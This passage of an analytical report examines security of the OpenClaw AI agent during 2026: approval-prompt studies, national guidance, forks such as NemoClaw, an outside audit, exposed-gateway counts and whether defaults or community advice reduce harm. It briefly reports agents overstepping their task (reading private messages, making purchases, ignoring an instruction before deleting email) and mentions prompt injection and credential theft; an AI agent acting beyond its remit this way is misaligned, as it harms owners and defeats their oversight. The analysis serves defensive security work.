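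Each student used OpenClaw for less than an hour, so the study can't show whether they would have kept wanting to approve its actions. It does suggest that new users want relatively few approval prompts, mainly before actions that reach other people and can't be undone.

Even a well-placed prompt may not stop the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to decide on every action blocked 60% of these extras, far better than the testers' 13.6%, perhaps because Yan described each action in plain language and the session took about 11 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, though,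 because some of the extras were fairly harmless.

A second group had an automatic reviewer, which handled 8 actions itself and correctly referred all 7 extras to the user. The users approved 46% of them anyway. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was working. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but this did not make them more careful. They approved 67% of the extras they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one.

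## March to November 2026: wider adoption, rival versions and official guidance

The winter's hardening guides mostly assumed that readers could use a terminal. By the summer of 2026, many OpenClaw users had never needed one. When OpenClaw introduced its new foundation, it wrote that "many had never written a line of code" before.

The project's GitHub star count fits that description. It was 247,000 on 2 March. *Multi-User OpenClaw*, a United Nations University post, gives 363,000 for April, and GitHub showed about 388,000 on 26 August. Programmers, the people most likely to star a project, had mostly found OpenClaw by the spring. After that, either growth slowed or the newcomers were people who don't use GitHub.

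### China promotes OpenClaw and restricts it

In China, OpenClaw drew both enthusiasm and official worry. Developers adapted it to the DeepSeek models and to Chinese messaging apps, and Tencent and the AI company Z.ai announced services based on it. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. Investors looked for companies that might gain from the "lobster trade", named after OpenClaw's mascot.

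In March, China's national authorities moved to keep OpenClaw out of state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing leaks, unauthorized deletion of data and heavy energy use. The country's computer emergency response centre warned of serious security risks, and by 23 March China had also released security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers.

Unlike a forum, a bank can check its office computers for OpenClaw and discipline whoever installed it, but an employee could still run the agent at home. People in a city that was trying to attract OpenClaw businesses could reasonably conclude that officials approved of using it. They would have learned about sandboxes and separate accounts only from the security guidance, not from the ban or the local support, and there are no figures on how many home users read the guidance.

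They would also have had trouble finding the advice earlier users had given each other. The best-known hardening guides were in English, and mainland China blocks Reddit and Discord. Chinese-language forums surely had their own advice, but the two large studies of OpenClaw users covered only Reddit and GitHub, so they can't show whether similar norms formed in China.

Someone who uses a company's version leaves many of these decisions to the company, which helps only if the company decides well. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an evaluation that found significant security weaknesses in OpenClaw and all five related products tested, including KimiClaw and QClaw.

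### People who never read the forums

Zheng and colleagues in Guangzhou describe three barriers for users without technical training. Security reports are full of jargon, so these users don't understand the threat. Those who do understand it can't find clear instructions in the documentation, and those who find out what to do may lack the skills to do it. Zheng and colleagues base this argument on older research on security software and don't measure how newcomers set up OpenClaw. The argument is still convincing, because one of the winter's guides took an experienced person seven to nine hours.

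Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 435,207 public posts by non-experts, in which requests for help with security and privacy were common and most people struggled to solve such problems alone. But people ask for help when they notice something wrong. A disabled sandbox produces no error message, so an owner whose agent is working well has no reason to ask.

The paper proposes Aegis4All, a skill that audits an installation, enforces rules on the agent's behaviour and guides the owner through repairs. It could spare a beginner most of the technical work. However, the beginner has to hear about it first, and then install an add-on written by strangers, which other guides had warned against. Someone who can't read code can't easily tell it from a malicious skill that promises the same protection.

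Some newcomers learned from people instead of forums. OpenClaw reported 34 ClawCon events in 16 countries within five months, with nearly 30,000 sign-ups. Its blog also features PJ, who began with his family's pest control business in Ocala and now helps other small companies get started and learn to run the agent themselves. Unlike the author of a written guide, a helper like PJ can look at a company's own installation. I would expect the events to teach less about safety, because an agent with wide access makes a better demonstration than a well-configured container.

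### Changing the default by copying the code

Users who dislike OpenClaw's defaults can change them and publish the result as a separate version, called a fork, because the licence lets anyone copy, modify and republish the code. Others can write a rival program. People who switch to a fork or a rival get its defaults without having to read a guide. If enough people leave, the original project also has a reason to adopt similar defaults.

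A fork with a safer default can spread a precaution without any norm in Bicchieri's sense, because people can switch to it without caring what other users do or expect. But somebody has to maintain the fork. According to OpenClaw, the project shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before it began work on version 2.0. A fork that fell a few weeks behind could have given its users a safer default but left them with flaws that the original had already fixed.

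GitHub counted 81,000 forks of OpenClaw by late August. It uses "fork" both for a rival version and for the copy that a contributor makes before proposing a change, and most of the 81,000 were probably contributors' copies or abandoned experiments.

A less laborious method is to leave OpenClaw's code unchanged and run it inside a safer system. UNU built a platform that does this for organizations. It gives each user a separate workspace in a locked-down container, writes OpenClaw's configuration automatically and restores the settings if anyone changes them. Each workspace can reach only approved services, and 93 automated tests check that users stay separated. Administrators adopt a new OpenClaw release by changing one version number.

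UNU describes the result as "more permissive than a local install while being more secure in practice". That is fair for a new workspace, which holds nothing of value. UNU also says the worst case is bad files, which the user can delete. But the platform lets people add keys for Slack, GitHub and other services, and an agent with a GitHub key can do damage outside its workspace.

### NanoClaw and NemoClaw

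NanoClaw is a rival to OpenClaw built around containers. The technology site VentureBeat compared it with OpenClaw 2.0 and wrote that NanoClaw has a smaller attack surface (fewer places where an attacker could get in) and that isolation is more fundamental to how it runs an agent. VentureBeat thought it might suit organizations that want a narrower security boundary. The journalist's comparison covered the programs' designs and did not test how well either withstands attacks.

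NemoClaw, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a wrapper. One command installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open models and OpenShell, a program that confines agents. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) lists what NemoClaw adds to OpenShell's ordinary protection:

- It filters sensitive environment variables from the host computer.
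- It removes compilers and a networking tool that an intruder could use.
- It makes the agent's home folder read-only and OpenClaw's own folder unchangeable, and lets the agent write only to a few other places.
- It limits how many processes can run at once.

| Version | Isolated from the start | Relation to OpenClaw | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OpenClaw | No; tools run on the host computer | – | OpenClaw |
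| OpenClaw with its sandbox turned on | Only after the owner changes a setting; tools then run in a container by default, and the gateway stays outside | Same program | OpenClaw |
| NanoClaw | Yes; containers are part of the basic design | Rival program | VentureBeat |
| NemoClaw | Yes; OpenClaw runs inside OpenShell with extra restrictions | Wrapper around OpenClaw | NVIDIA |

NemoClaw's filter addresses a real danger, since Johann Rehberger's 2025 attack on OpenHands stole access tokens from environment variables. But NemoClaw also automates the connection to Telegram, Slack and Discord, and an agent connected this way can still send messages to the wrong people, even if the owner's computer is well protected. NanoClaw's containers don't prevent this either.

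No available figures show whether users preferred the safer versions. OpenClaw claimed in the summer that "4.5 million new claws" were appearing every week, but didn't define a claw. That weekly figure is almost 12 times the total number of stars the project had collected by late August. If it counts agents, one person may have many of them, as on Moltbook, where users had an average of 88 each. NanoClaw and NemoClaw have no comparable count, so their share couldn't be calculated even with a reliable total for OpenClaw.

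The NemoClaw users that OpenClaw names, Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes, are large companies that build engineering software or industrial equipment and have security staff to compare the options. OpenClaw also describes Scout, a Microsoft product based on its code, as having "enterprise-grade security and controls". A home user could also install NemoClaw, but would first have to know that the standard version lacks a sandbox by default and that this matters. The hardening guides depend on much the same knowledge. I suspect the safer versions mostly reached organizations that could have secured the standard one themselves.

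### Singapore's guidance and the users' own advice

On 14 May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and digital technology, published detailed advice on OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) describes the program's configurations as "permissive by default" and says that users should be ready to add safeguards themselves. Much of its advice had already appeared in the guides from the winter.

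| IMDA's advice | Earlier advice from users and guide writers |
|---|---|
| Keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data | Anderson, Vaughn, Auth0 and Lucktemberg all recommended a separate machine or environment |
| Give the agent its own accounts and short-lived credentials | Anderson gave it separate accounts; Auth0 wanted short-lived tokens |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Auth0 recommended this for listed commands |
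| Send outgoing traffic through a filter | Lucktemberg allowed only listed sites |
| Use only skills that people can inspect | Vaughn told readers not to install code they couldn't read |
| Divide work among agents with narrow roles | A helper in a forum thread suggested a separate "reader" agent for untrusted text |

The overlap does not show that IMDA borrowed from users. IMDA credits its own framework for AI agents, two Singapore government agencies and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Its references include the Chinese guidance from March and material from Microsoft's security team and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, but no forum thread or hardening guide. Least privilege and isolation were standard advice long before OpenClaw, so both groups could have drawn on the same earlier sources. Some knowledge may also have passed through Tencent, which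 advised IMDA and supplied OpenClaw with full-time maintainers, though nobody has documented this.

Users were giving safety advice before official guidance appeared. In late January, eric-burel told Hacker News readers to turn on the sandbox, three and a half months before IMDA published its guidance.

IMDA goes further than the guides in a few places. It tells users to test each safeguard by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do. An owner who had misread OpenClaw's sandbox settings would have discovered the mistake this way in a minute or two. Another test is to ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and confirm that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. IMDA also wants the system to enforce approval, because an instruction to the model can be bypassed or "forgotten", as Summer Yue found with her inbox in February. IMDA's list of actions that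 need approval includes sending messages outside the organization, which Auth0's list omits.

It recommends that the agent never hold real credentials. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real key on the way out. A hijacked agent could still misuse the key through that service, but it couldn't copy the key and send it to someone else. This setup is good protection for a company, but a hobbyist running an agent on a Mac mini is unlikely to build it.

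One misleading passage in IMDA's guidance warns that "Dockers or VMs" may not isolate an agent well enough because containers share the core of the host's operating system. That is true of containers but not of virtual machines, which Anderson had recommended. A reader who took the warning literally might see no reason to choose a virtual machine, the stronger option.

Other advice would stop people from using OpenClaw as its marketing suggests. IMDA tells individuals to avoid using it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It also advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods, but the agent's heartbeat wakes it whether or not its owner is there. IMDA acknowledges this conflict between safety and usefulness, and asks that any acceptance of risk be deliberate, "not the result of default configurations that were overlooked". A newcomer who has never heard of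 a sandbox will almost certainly overlook the defaults.

Six cybersecurity authorities, including Australia's cyber security centre and the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency, also issued joint guidance. According to Zheng and colleagues, it urges care in adopting AI agents in general and sets out best practices for securing them. The guidance can influence what organizations buy and permit, but an individual owner would still have to work out which OpenClaw settings correspond to each recommendation.

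### A foundation and an outside audit

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and promised that a foundation would look after OpenClaw. By the summer the OpenClaw Foundation was a US non-profit with a paid staff of ten, including six engineers. The University of Michigan was its largest donor, and OpenAI was also a major donor. The Foundation convened groups of partners to work on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and use in companies.

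A foundation can pay people to fix flaws, which volunteers had been doing in their spare time, and can change a default for every new user at once. But the foundation's announcement says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", so the choice of defaults stayed largely with him. None of the four groups it names focuses on safer settings for home users.

OpenClaw had acknowledged on its security site that contributors could offer only their best effort, and it planned a dedicated review of the whole codebase to find deeper problems. Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, provided an outside audit. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme filed 51 issues and 64 pull requests across 19 open-source projects in its first week. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers check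 the findings before maintainers see them and help to write the fixes. This would have been welcome to OpenClaw's maintainers, who had spent the spring sorting through invalid reports.

The project published the results in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's post, reports 24 confirmed flaws: two high, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers fixed everything that needed action. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1, which is OpenClaw 2.0, and in 2026.7.33, a version for people who want fewer changes.

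In several of the flaws, one part of the program checked what a person was allowed to do, and a later part acted without that information. The flaw that Hacker News readers had argued about in April was of this type. In other cases, the program checked one thing and then acted on another, or a long-running task continued after the owner had withdrawn its access. This last problem matters for an agent that works for hours, because a worried owner would naturally try to stop it by withdrawing access.

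OpenAI ran the programme, donated to the Foundation and employed Steinberger, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. It also wanted to find flaws before attackers did, and the audit found two serious ones. The absence of critical flaws is encouraging, but it does not rule out a full takeover, since researchers at Texas A&M had already achieved one by combining three lesser flaws. The reported findings also cover only mistakes in the code, so the developers' choice to leave the sandbox off by default would not affect the audit's total.

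### OpenClaw 2.0

The project released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August, after nearly seven weeks without an update. It contained more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors. The developers had initially set out to simplify installation. Setup now looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models already on the computer. The developers removed or postponed much of the configuration, and new users finish the rest by talking to the agent. A new Mac installer followed.

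By the autumn, a newcomer could have a working agent without ever facing the command line, the test that Shadow had set in January.

OpenClaw's announcement also gives two examples of how an agent's role can grow. At first, the agent watches one inbox for emails from the children's school. Later, the owner's brother asks which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent searches the email for the receipt and sends him the answer. In the announcement's words, "The Claw just does it." The developers had described the same progression in their January security advice, and the announcement now presents it as the product's attraction. The students in the Virginia Tech study had wanted to approve actions like the second example, in which an agent sends someone information from private email.

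The release improved some protections. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that setup now stops a network installation that would let others access OpenClaw without a login. Version 2.0 also let several people share a session with an agent, but the developers warned that the sharing controls were not a security boundary, so a user who shares a session with an untrusted colleague is relying on that colleague's good behaviour.

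The sandbox stayed off by default. In a review headlined "OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire", The Register criticized this and the unencrypted storage of passwords and keys. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw available to more people without "bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

The maintainers offer a partial defence in their posts. Steinberger wrote in the spring that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent", and that groups and companies should turn on sandboxing. The maintainers also argue in OpenClaw's post that nothing that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins "is safe by default". On this view, the sandbox mainly protects an owner from other people who use the same agent. But a single owner's agent also reads email from strangers, and it can misunderstand the owner. The June version of OpenClaw's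 own documentation recommends the sandbox for limiting the damage when the model "does something dumb".

A better practical argument, which the maintainers don't make in these posts, is that turning on OpenClaw's sandbox for everyone would have broken many new installations. Some of those users would then have searched for the setting to turn it off again. As of May, the sandbox used Docker unless the owner chose another method. The owner had to build the container's files before the first run, and anything that needed the programming environment Node wouldn't work without further changes. The container also had no network connection, so installing software in it would fail.

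NVIDIA's NemoClaw weakens this argument, because it installs OpenClaw and a sandbox with one command. OpenClaw's developers could also have kept the default but had the agent explain the sandbox in plain language during the new setup conversation and ask whether to use it. Sandboxing would still depend on the user's answer, but newcomers would know they had a choice.

The maintainers explain their reasoning about approval prompts more explicitly. OpenClaw's security roadmap from May says that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, so after a few minutes "users flip on YOLO mode". The developers responded by making prompts less frequent and clearer. They made the program check inside compound commands, so that the prompt shows a deletion hidden in a harmless-looking wrapper. They also let owners approve actions from chat apps. On an iPhone, owners can react to the agent's message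 with a "like" to allow an action once or a "dislike" to refuse it. This solves the problem of prompts appearing on a screen nobody is watching, but it also makes approving a deletion as easy as reacting to a message.

"OpenClaw is not becoming less powerful," the roadmap says, and its developers refuse to promise risk-free agents. This is honest, and reasonable towards users who know what they have installed. The Register's criticism carries more weight for the people version 2.0 was meant to attract, because they are the least likely to know what they have installed.

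Later releases continued in the same direction. The September release notes, *v2026.9.1*, open with diagrams inside conversations, a fuller Android app and more reliable updates. In the autumn the project added a scanner from Tencent to its checks on skills, which protects newcomers without requiring them to do anything. It also introduced OpenClaw Enterprise for "managing persistent agents in sensitive environments". None of the headlines on OpenClaw's blog up to 25 November announces a sandbox that is on by default for everyone else.

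## Do community norms or developer defaults do more to reduce harm?

OpenClaw's developers left the sandbox off by default, even in version 2.0, while users kept telling each other to turn it on. For the gateway, the advice and the default mostly agreed. Users who wrote hardening guides advised owners to keep it off the public internet, and according to the official guide it was already local. Security companies can check from outside whether a gateway is reachable, which they can't do for a sandbox or a mailbox. That makes the gateway the best available test of what advice and defaults achieve, although the published numbers are hard to interpret.

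### What the gateway's default was

Accounts of OpenClaw's default network setting contradict each other. At the end of January, *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, described a default that accepted only local connections. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on research by the security firm SecurityScorecard, wrote that a new installation accepted connections on every network address.

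Whether OpenClaw's gateway is open to the network by default depends on how the owner installs OpenClaw. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review of the source code posted on GitHub, found that in version 2026.2.6-3 the gateway listened only locally if the owner installed it directly on a computer, but on all network addresses if the owner used the supplied Docker Compose file. The review overstates OpenClaw's safety elsewhere, saying that commands need human approval by default, which OpenClaw's own documentation contradicts. Its gateway finding is better supported, because it quotes the line of code that sets the address, and OpenClaw's current *Network exposure* documentation describes the same split between ordinary computers and containers.

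The developers had a practical reason for the difference. A container has its own network, so a gateway that listens only inside it can't receive connections from a browser on the same computer. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains that the Docker setup script therefore uses the wider setting, "lan". Whether strangers can then connect depends on the surrounding network and on how the owner publishes the container's port. Docker also routes traffic to published ports around some of the computer's ordinary firewall rules, so a port the owner had blocked might still be open.

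Users have recommended running agents in Docker since AutoGPT, and it is the community's best-known advice, but moving OpenClaw into Docker meant giving up its local-only default. In February, a user called davidtkeane found a Docker installation set to "lan", with its port open on every address of the host computer. Part of the fix was to put `127.0.0.1`, a computer's address for itself, in front of the port number.

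The developers changed the rules about who could log in more than they changed the address. OpenClaw's *Changelog* lists four relevant releases in January.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2026.1.8 | Strangers who message the agent need the owner's approval; before this, an agent without an allowlist could answer anyone |
| 2026.1.10 | Setup creates an access token, which works like a long password, even for a local gateway |
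| 2026.1.24-3 | The gateway is stricter about connections that look local only because another program on the machine forwards them |
| 2026.1.29 | The gateway requires some form of login, and broadcasts less about itself on the local network |

Later, OpenClaw made the gateway create a token at startup if the owner had not set one, and again let owners run a local gateway without a login. It also changed the launch script for Podman, an alternative to Docker, from "lan" to local-only.

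### Why the counts differ so much

The highest published count of exposed instances is almost a thousand times the lowest. OpenClaw's growth explains some of the difference, but the scanners also counted different things.

The smallest counts of exposed instances come from the last week of January. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, dates a researcher's report of "hundreds" of exposed control interfaces to 25 January. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* found 635 reachable control panels between 26 and 28 January. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong (HKU ITS), mentions more than 900 instances that required no login.

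The numbers then rose quickly. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reports two sets of counts from the security firm Bitsight. Its general scan, which covers hundreds of ports and sweeps the internet slowly, had found almost 1,000 instances by 27 January. A dedicated daily scan of OpenClaw's usual port then found more than 30,000 by 8 February. Censys searched for the titles of control pages and found 21,639 on 31 January. SecurityScorecard searched for the project's icons, security certificates and domain names. Its early total was 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

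*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives two later figures, a February peak of 135,000 from SecurityScorecard and 63,070 from a search of Censys data on 31 March. The largest totals come from a public "watchboard" that lists exposed installations. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) reports its total as 250,586, and *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) reports it as 605,904.

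| Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | 635 | Control panels reachable over the web | Modat |
| Late January | 900+ | Instances that asked for no login | HKU ITS |
| 1–27 January | Almost 1,000 | Distinct instances seen so far by a slow general scan | Cruz |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with one of two older titles | Censys |
| 27 January–8 February | 30,000+ | Distinct instances seen on any day, on one port | Cruz |
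| Early February | 40,214 | Instances matched by icon, certificate or domain name | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's peak | CyberDesserts |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that Censys identified on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| Undated | 250,586 | Entries on the watchboard | AI Insight Log |
| Undated | 605,904 | Entries on the watchboard | fanweixiao |

Cruz's 30,000 is a running total that includes people who tried OpenClaw for one afternoon, so the number online on any one day may have been much lower. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 counts instances, and counting internet addresses instead would reduce it by more than a quarter. The watchboard's highest total deserves the least weight because it is more than four times the largest figure from a security company, and the page also promotes a commercial service for running agents.

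"Exposed" also covers different situations. Censys found that most of its 21,639 instances asked for a token before showing anything, so a stranger could reach the login page but not the agent. HKU ITS's 900 instances had no such protection, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers skipped prompt injection and sent commands directly to the gateway. But there is little evidence of how often such attacks harmed real owners. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed instances to earlier breaches, which SiliconANGLE took as a sign that some had already been compromised. However, many instances ran on rented servers, and a link to an earlier breach doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

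### Did exposure fall?

CyberDesserts argues that the number of exposed OpenClaw instances fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and credits public warnings and safer configurations. A real drop of that size would be the best evidence from the period this report covers that advice works, but CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys' count of 63,070, and two companies with different methods can get different totals on the same day.

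Censys' own figures rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 two months later. The two counts aren't fully comparable either, because the January search used page titles and the March search used Censys' label for the software. Still, the increase is consistent with SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, in which a researcher says exposure usually declines after a first scan but was growing in this case.

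The number of users was also growing, so the rise in exposed gateways doesn't mean that owners had become more careless. OpenClaw's GitHub stars more than tripled between the end of January and April, and Censys' count of exposed gateways roughly tripled over about the same period. If stars followed installations even loosely, the share of owners who exposed their gateway may hardly have changed.

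The software change on 29 January can't explain a fall or a rise in these totals. It made owners set a login but didn't close any ports, so a newly protected gateway would still appear in most scans. Measuring its effect would require tracking the share of instances with no login, using the same method before and after, which none of the published counts does. SecurityScorecard's data also show how slowly a new default reaches existing users. In early February, about ten days after the final renaming, 78% of the exposed instances it found still displayed one of the project's two older names. Cruz even saw the number running the Moltbot version increase after the project dropped that name.

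Modat's study has the most useful evidence about the default itself. Besides searching for control panels, Modat looked for machines that announced OpenClaw through mDNS, which devices use to find each other on a local network. It found 1,487 such machines from the public internet, where these announcements shouldn't be visible. The owners had evidently not locked down these machines, yet only 88 (6%) had a control panel that outsiders could open. Firewalls may have protected some of the others, but the gateway's local-only default is the most likely explanation for the majority.

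A bad default exposed information about the same machines. Early versions used mDNS to announce the computer's name, folder paths and remote-login port to any device on the network, and most owners had probably never heard of mDNS. In version 2026.1.29, the developers made a shorter announcement the default. No guide could have fixed this as thoroughly, because hardly anyone would have known to look for the problem.

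### What happened with databases

MongoDB, an open-source database, went through a similar change a decade earlier. It originally accepted connections from any address and required no password. Its developers limited the official Linux packages to local connections by default in version 2.6 (2014) and extended this to every build in version 3.6 (2017). John Matherly, founder of the scanning service Shodan, found about 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015. That December, in *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* (2015), he reported at least 35,000.

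So exposure was still growing more than a year after the first change. Matherly noticed that many of the open databases ran version 3.0 and concluded that their owners had switched off the safe setting. That was probably true of some, but anyone who installed version 3.0 without the official package still got the old default, much as OpenClaw's Docker users did. Both counts were taken after the first change, so they can't show how many databases it kept off the internet. In January 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases and left ransom notes.

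Other developers chose defaults that still protected owners who had opened the port. Redis, another database, added a "protected mode" in 2016 that refuses outside connections if the owner has set no password. Elasticsearch, a search engine for large collections of data, turned on its login system by default in 2022. OpenClaw similarly requires a login for any gateway open to other machines. Docker began blocking other machines on the local network from reaching container ports that the owner never published in version 28 of its engine, but this does not protect an OpenClaw owner who published the gateway's port.

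The comparison with databases holds for the gateway, because the danger in both cases is that a stranger connects from outside. It doesn't hold for most of what can go wrong with an agent. Restricting a database to local connections keeps out strangers' messages, but an agent with a local-only gateway can still read them in its owner's email.

Research outside computing gives a rough idea of how strongly defaults affect choices. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with wide variation between studies. If 20% of people choose something when they have to opt in, an effect of this size would raise that to about 45% when they have to opt out.

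Most such studies concern a single decision, like whether to join a savings plan, whereas a sandbox gives its owner another reason to turn it off each time it blocks a task. Many people never open a program's settings, though, so a default that doesn't interfere with people's tasks could do much better than 45%.

### A worked example

An example with invented inputs shows how much depends on these shares. Suppose there are 100,000 installations, each with a 2% chance of a serious loss in a year without a sandbox and a 0.4% chance with one. If nobody used a sandbox, we would expect 2,000 losses that year.

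If users advise each other to turn the sandbox on and 20% do, the 20,000 sandboxed installations have 80 losses and the other 80,000 have 1,600, for a total of 1,680. If the developers instead turn it on by default and 80% of users leave it on, the sandboxed installations have 320 losses and the others have 400, for a total of 720.

But sandboxed users might then connect more accounts or share more folders with the agent. If this raises their risk to 1.2%, the default leads to 1,360 losses and half its benefit is gone.

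| Invented scenario | Share sandboxed | Yearly risk with sandbox | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandboxes | 0% | – | 2,000 |
| Advice | 20% | 0.4% | 1,680 |
| Advice, then more access | 20% | 1.2% | 1,840 |
| Default that most people keep | 80% | 0.4% | 720 |
| The same default, then more access | 80% | 1.2% | 1,360 |
| Default that 45% keep | 45% | 0.4% | 1,280 |
| The same default, then more access | 45% | 1.2% | 1,640 |

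The default reduces harm more than advice does in every pair of rows with the same risk, and it would do so whenever more than 20% of people kept it. But the difference can be very small. If only 45% keep the sandbox and then take more risks, while the people who follow advice stay careful, the totals are 1,640 for the default and 1,680 for advice.

It is hard to say whether people who set up a sandbox themselves would take more risks than people who got one by default. Those who set it up know they have it, and may feel safe enough to connect another account. Default users may not know it exists, in which case it can't make them bolder. But it is also more likely to get in their way, and they may share a whole documents folder with the agent just to get rid of an error message.

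The example also treats all users as alike. If only careful people follow advice, the true total with advice would be higher than 1,680. A default also reaches careless users, who have more to gain from it.

### The case for norms

Users can react faster than developers. Anyone who followed the Hacker News advice in late January to turn on the sandbox has had ten months of protection, while the sandbox is still off by default.

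Community advice also covers decisions that developers can't make for users through defaults. The most common advice on Reddit is to limit what the agent can reach, and the right limits depend on facts only the owner knows, such as whether a mailbox holds newsletters or divorce papers.

Community advice can become a default. Researchers and users were complaining about open gateways by 25 January, and within days the developers had removed the option to run without a login. They didn't give the complaints as the reason in the release notes, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. A norm that becomes a default also protects people who never heard of it, so counting only the people who followed the advice understates its effect.

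Bad advice spreads through the same channels, which weakens this argument. Cruz blames much of the exposure on online influencers who recommended running OpenClaw on a rented cloud server, some of whom warned in the same videos that there were "absolutely no guardrails". The hardening guides also recommended a rented server, because it keeps the agent away from the owner's laptop. But the owner then has to reach the control page remotely, and the easiest way is to open it to the internet. The careful guides explained how to avoid this. A viewer who rented a server without following that part of the advice was arguably worse off than someone who installed OpenClaw at home and kept the default settings.

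Good norms do not reliably become defaults. The developers acted quickly on gateway logins, which caused users little trouble, but they have not turned the sandbox on by default, which would break some people's installations. Developers seem most likely to build a norm into the software when the change disrupts users little, so the more disruptive precautions are left to individual users.

### The case for defaults

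Safe defaults protect even people who read nothing. Cruz complains that most users click "next, next, next, finish" without understanding what they are configuring. This is an argument against relying on warnings and for setting safe defaults, since users who click through them still end up with a safe installation. Modat's figures suggest that this happened with the gateway on most of the machines it found. Defaults also don't depend on attention, whereas people who approve commands one at a time soon stop reading them.

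The usual objection to strict defaults is that people turn them off. Cruz describes how this happened with OpenClaw's gateway. An owner who wanted to use the control page from another computer changed the setting from local to "lan". The page then displayed an error, because OpenClaw recognized the owner's device using security functions that browsers block on unencrypted pages. The error message listed a safer solution, a private network service called Tailscale, but also a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that skipped the device check. Many people chose the setting. OpenClaw still asked for a password, but it accepted the single letter "a".

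Other owners put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic, in front of the gateway. Every visitor then appeared to be connecting from the computer running OpenClaw, and some of these installations let anyone in without a login. Owners would have been safer if the developers had offered a convenient way to connect from outside from the start.

The developers sometimes instructed people to loosen the default, and those who followed these instructions were not being reckless. OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* explains that a local-only gateway is unreachable in an ordinary Docker setup, and that the owner should switch to "lan" or give the container direct use of the host's network.

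But the later changes show that developers can make a strict default easier to use. In the current version, device recognition also works on unencrypted pages, which removes the cause of the error that led people to use `allowInsecureAuth`. When the gateway uses a password or token, it refuses unidentified proxies on the same machine. It also rejects blank passwords, and the audit command warns about any shorter than 24 characters. Owners can still put the gateway on the public internet, but they now have fewer reasons to, and the gateway is better protected if they do.

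On this evidence, defaults do more than norms where a safe setting barely inconveniences the user. With a local gateway, for example, the owner can still talk to the agent through a chat app. Turning the sandbox on for everyone would probably prevent more losses than advice has, but many people would turn it off again, so the gain would be well below what the 80% in the worked example suggests. Once the agent is running, the choice of which accounts to connect matters most. The only default to rely on there is to connect none, and everyone who uses the agent has to change it.

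### A study that could settle it

None of this evidence cleanly separates the effects of advice from those of defaults, since the same people were often subject to both. Comparing OpenClaw with rivals such as NanoClaw wouldn't help either, because the programs differ in far more than one setting.

The OpenClaw Foundation could test this with an experiment. It would ask new users for consent during setup, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would get the current default, with the sandbox off. The second would get the same default plus a short message recommending the sandbox and explaining how to turn it on. The third would get the sandbox already on, with equally clear instructions for turning it off. No group would have less protection than new users have today.

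After one, three and twelve months, the program would report whether the sandbox was still on, which kinds of account the user had connected and which folders the agent could reach. This would show how many people keep the default and whether they grant more access afterwards. The worked example used invented figures for both. Users would also report any loss of data, money or privacy, and researchers would check these reports without knowing which group each user was in. The reports would still undercount leaks, but random assignment should make the undercount similar in each group.

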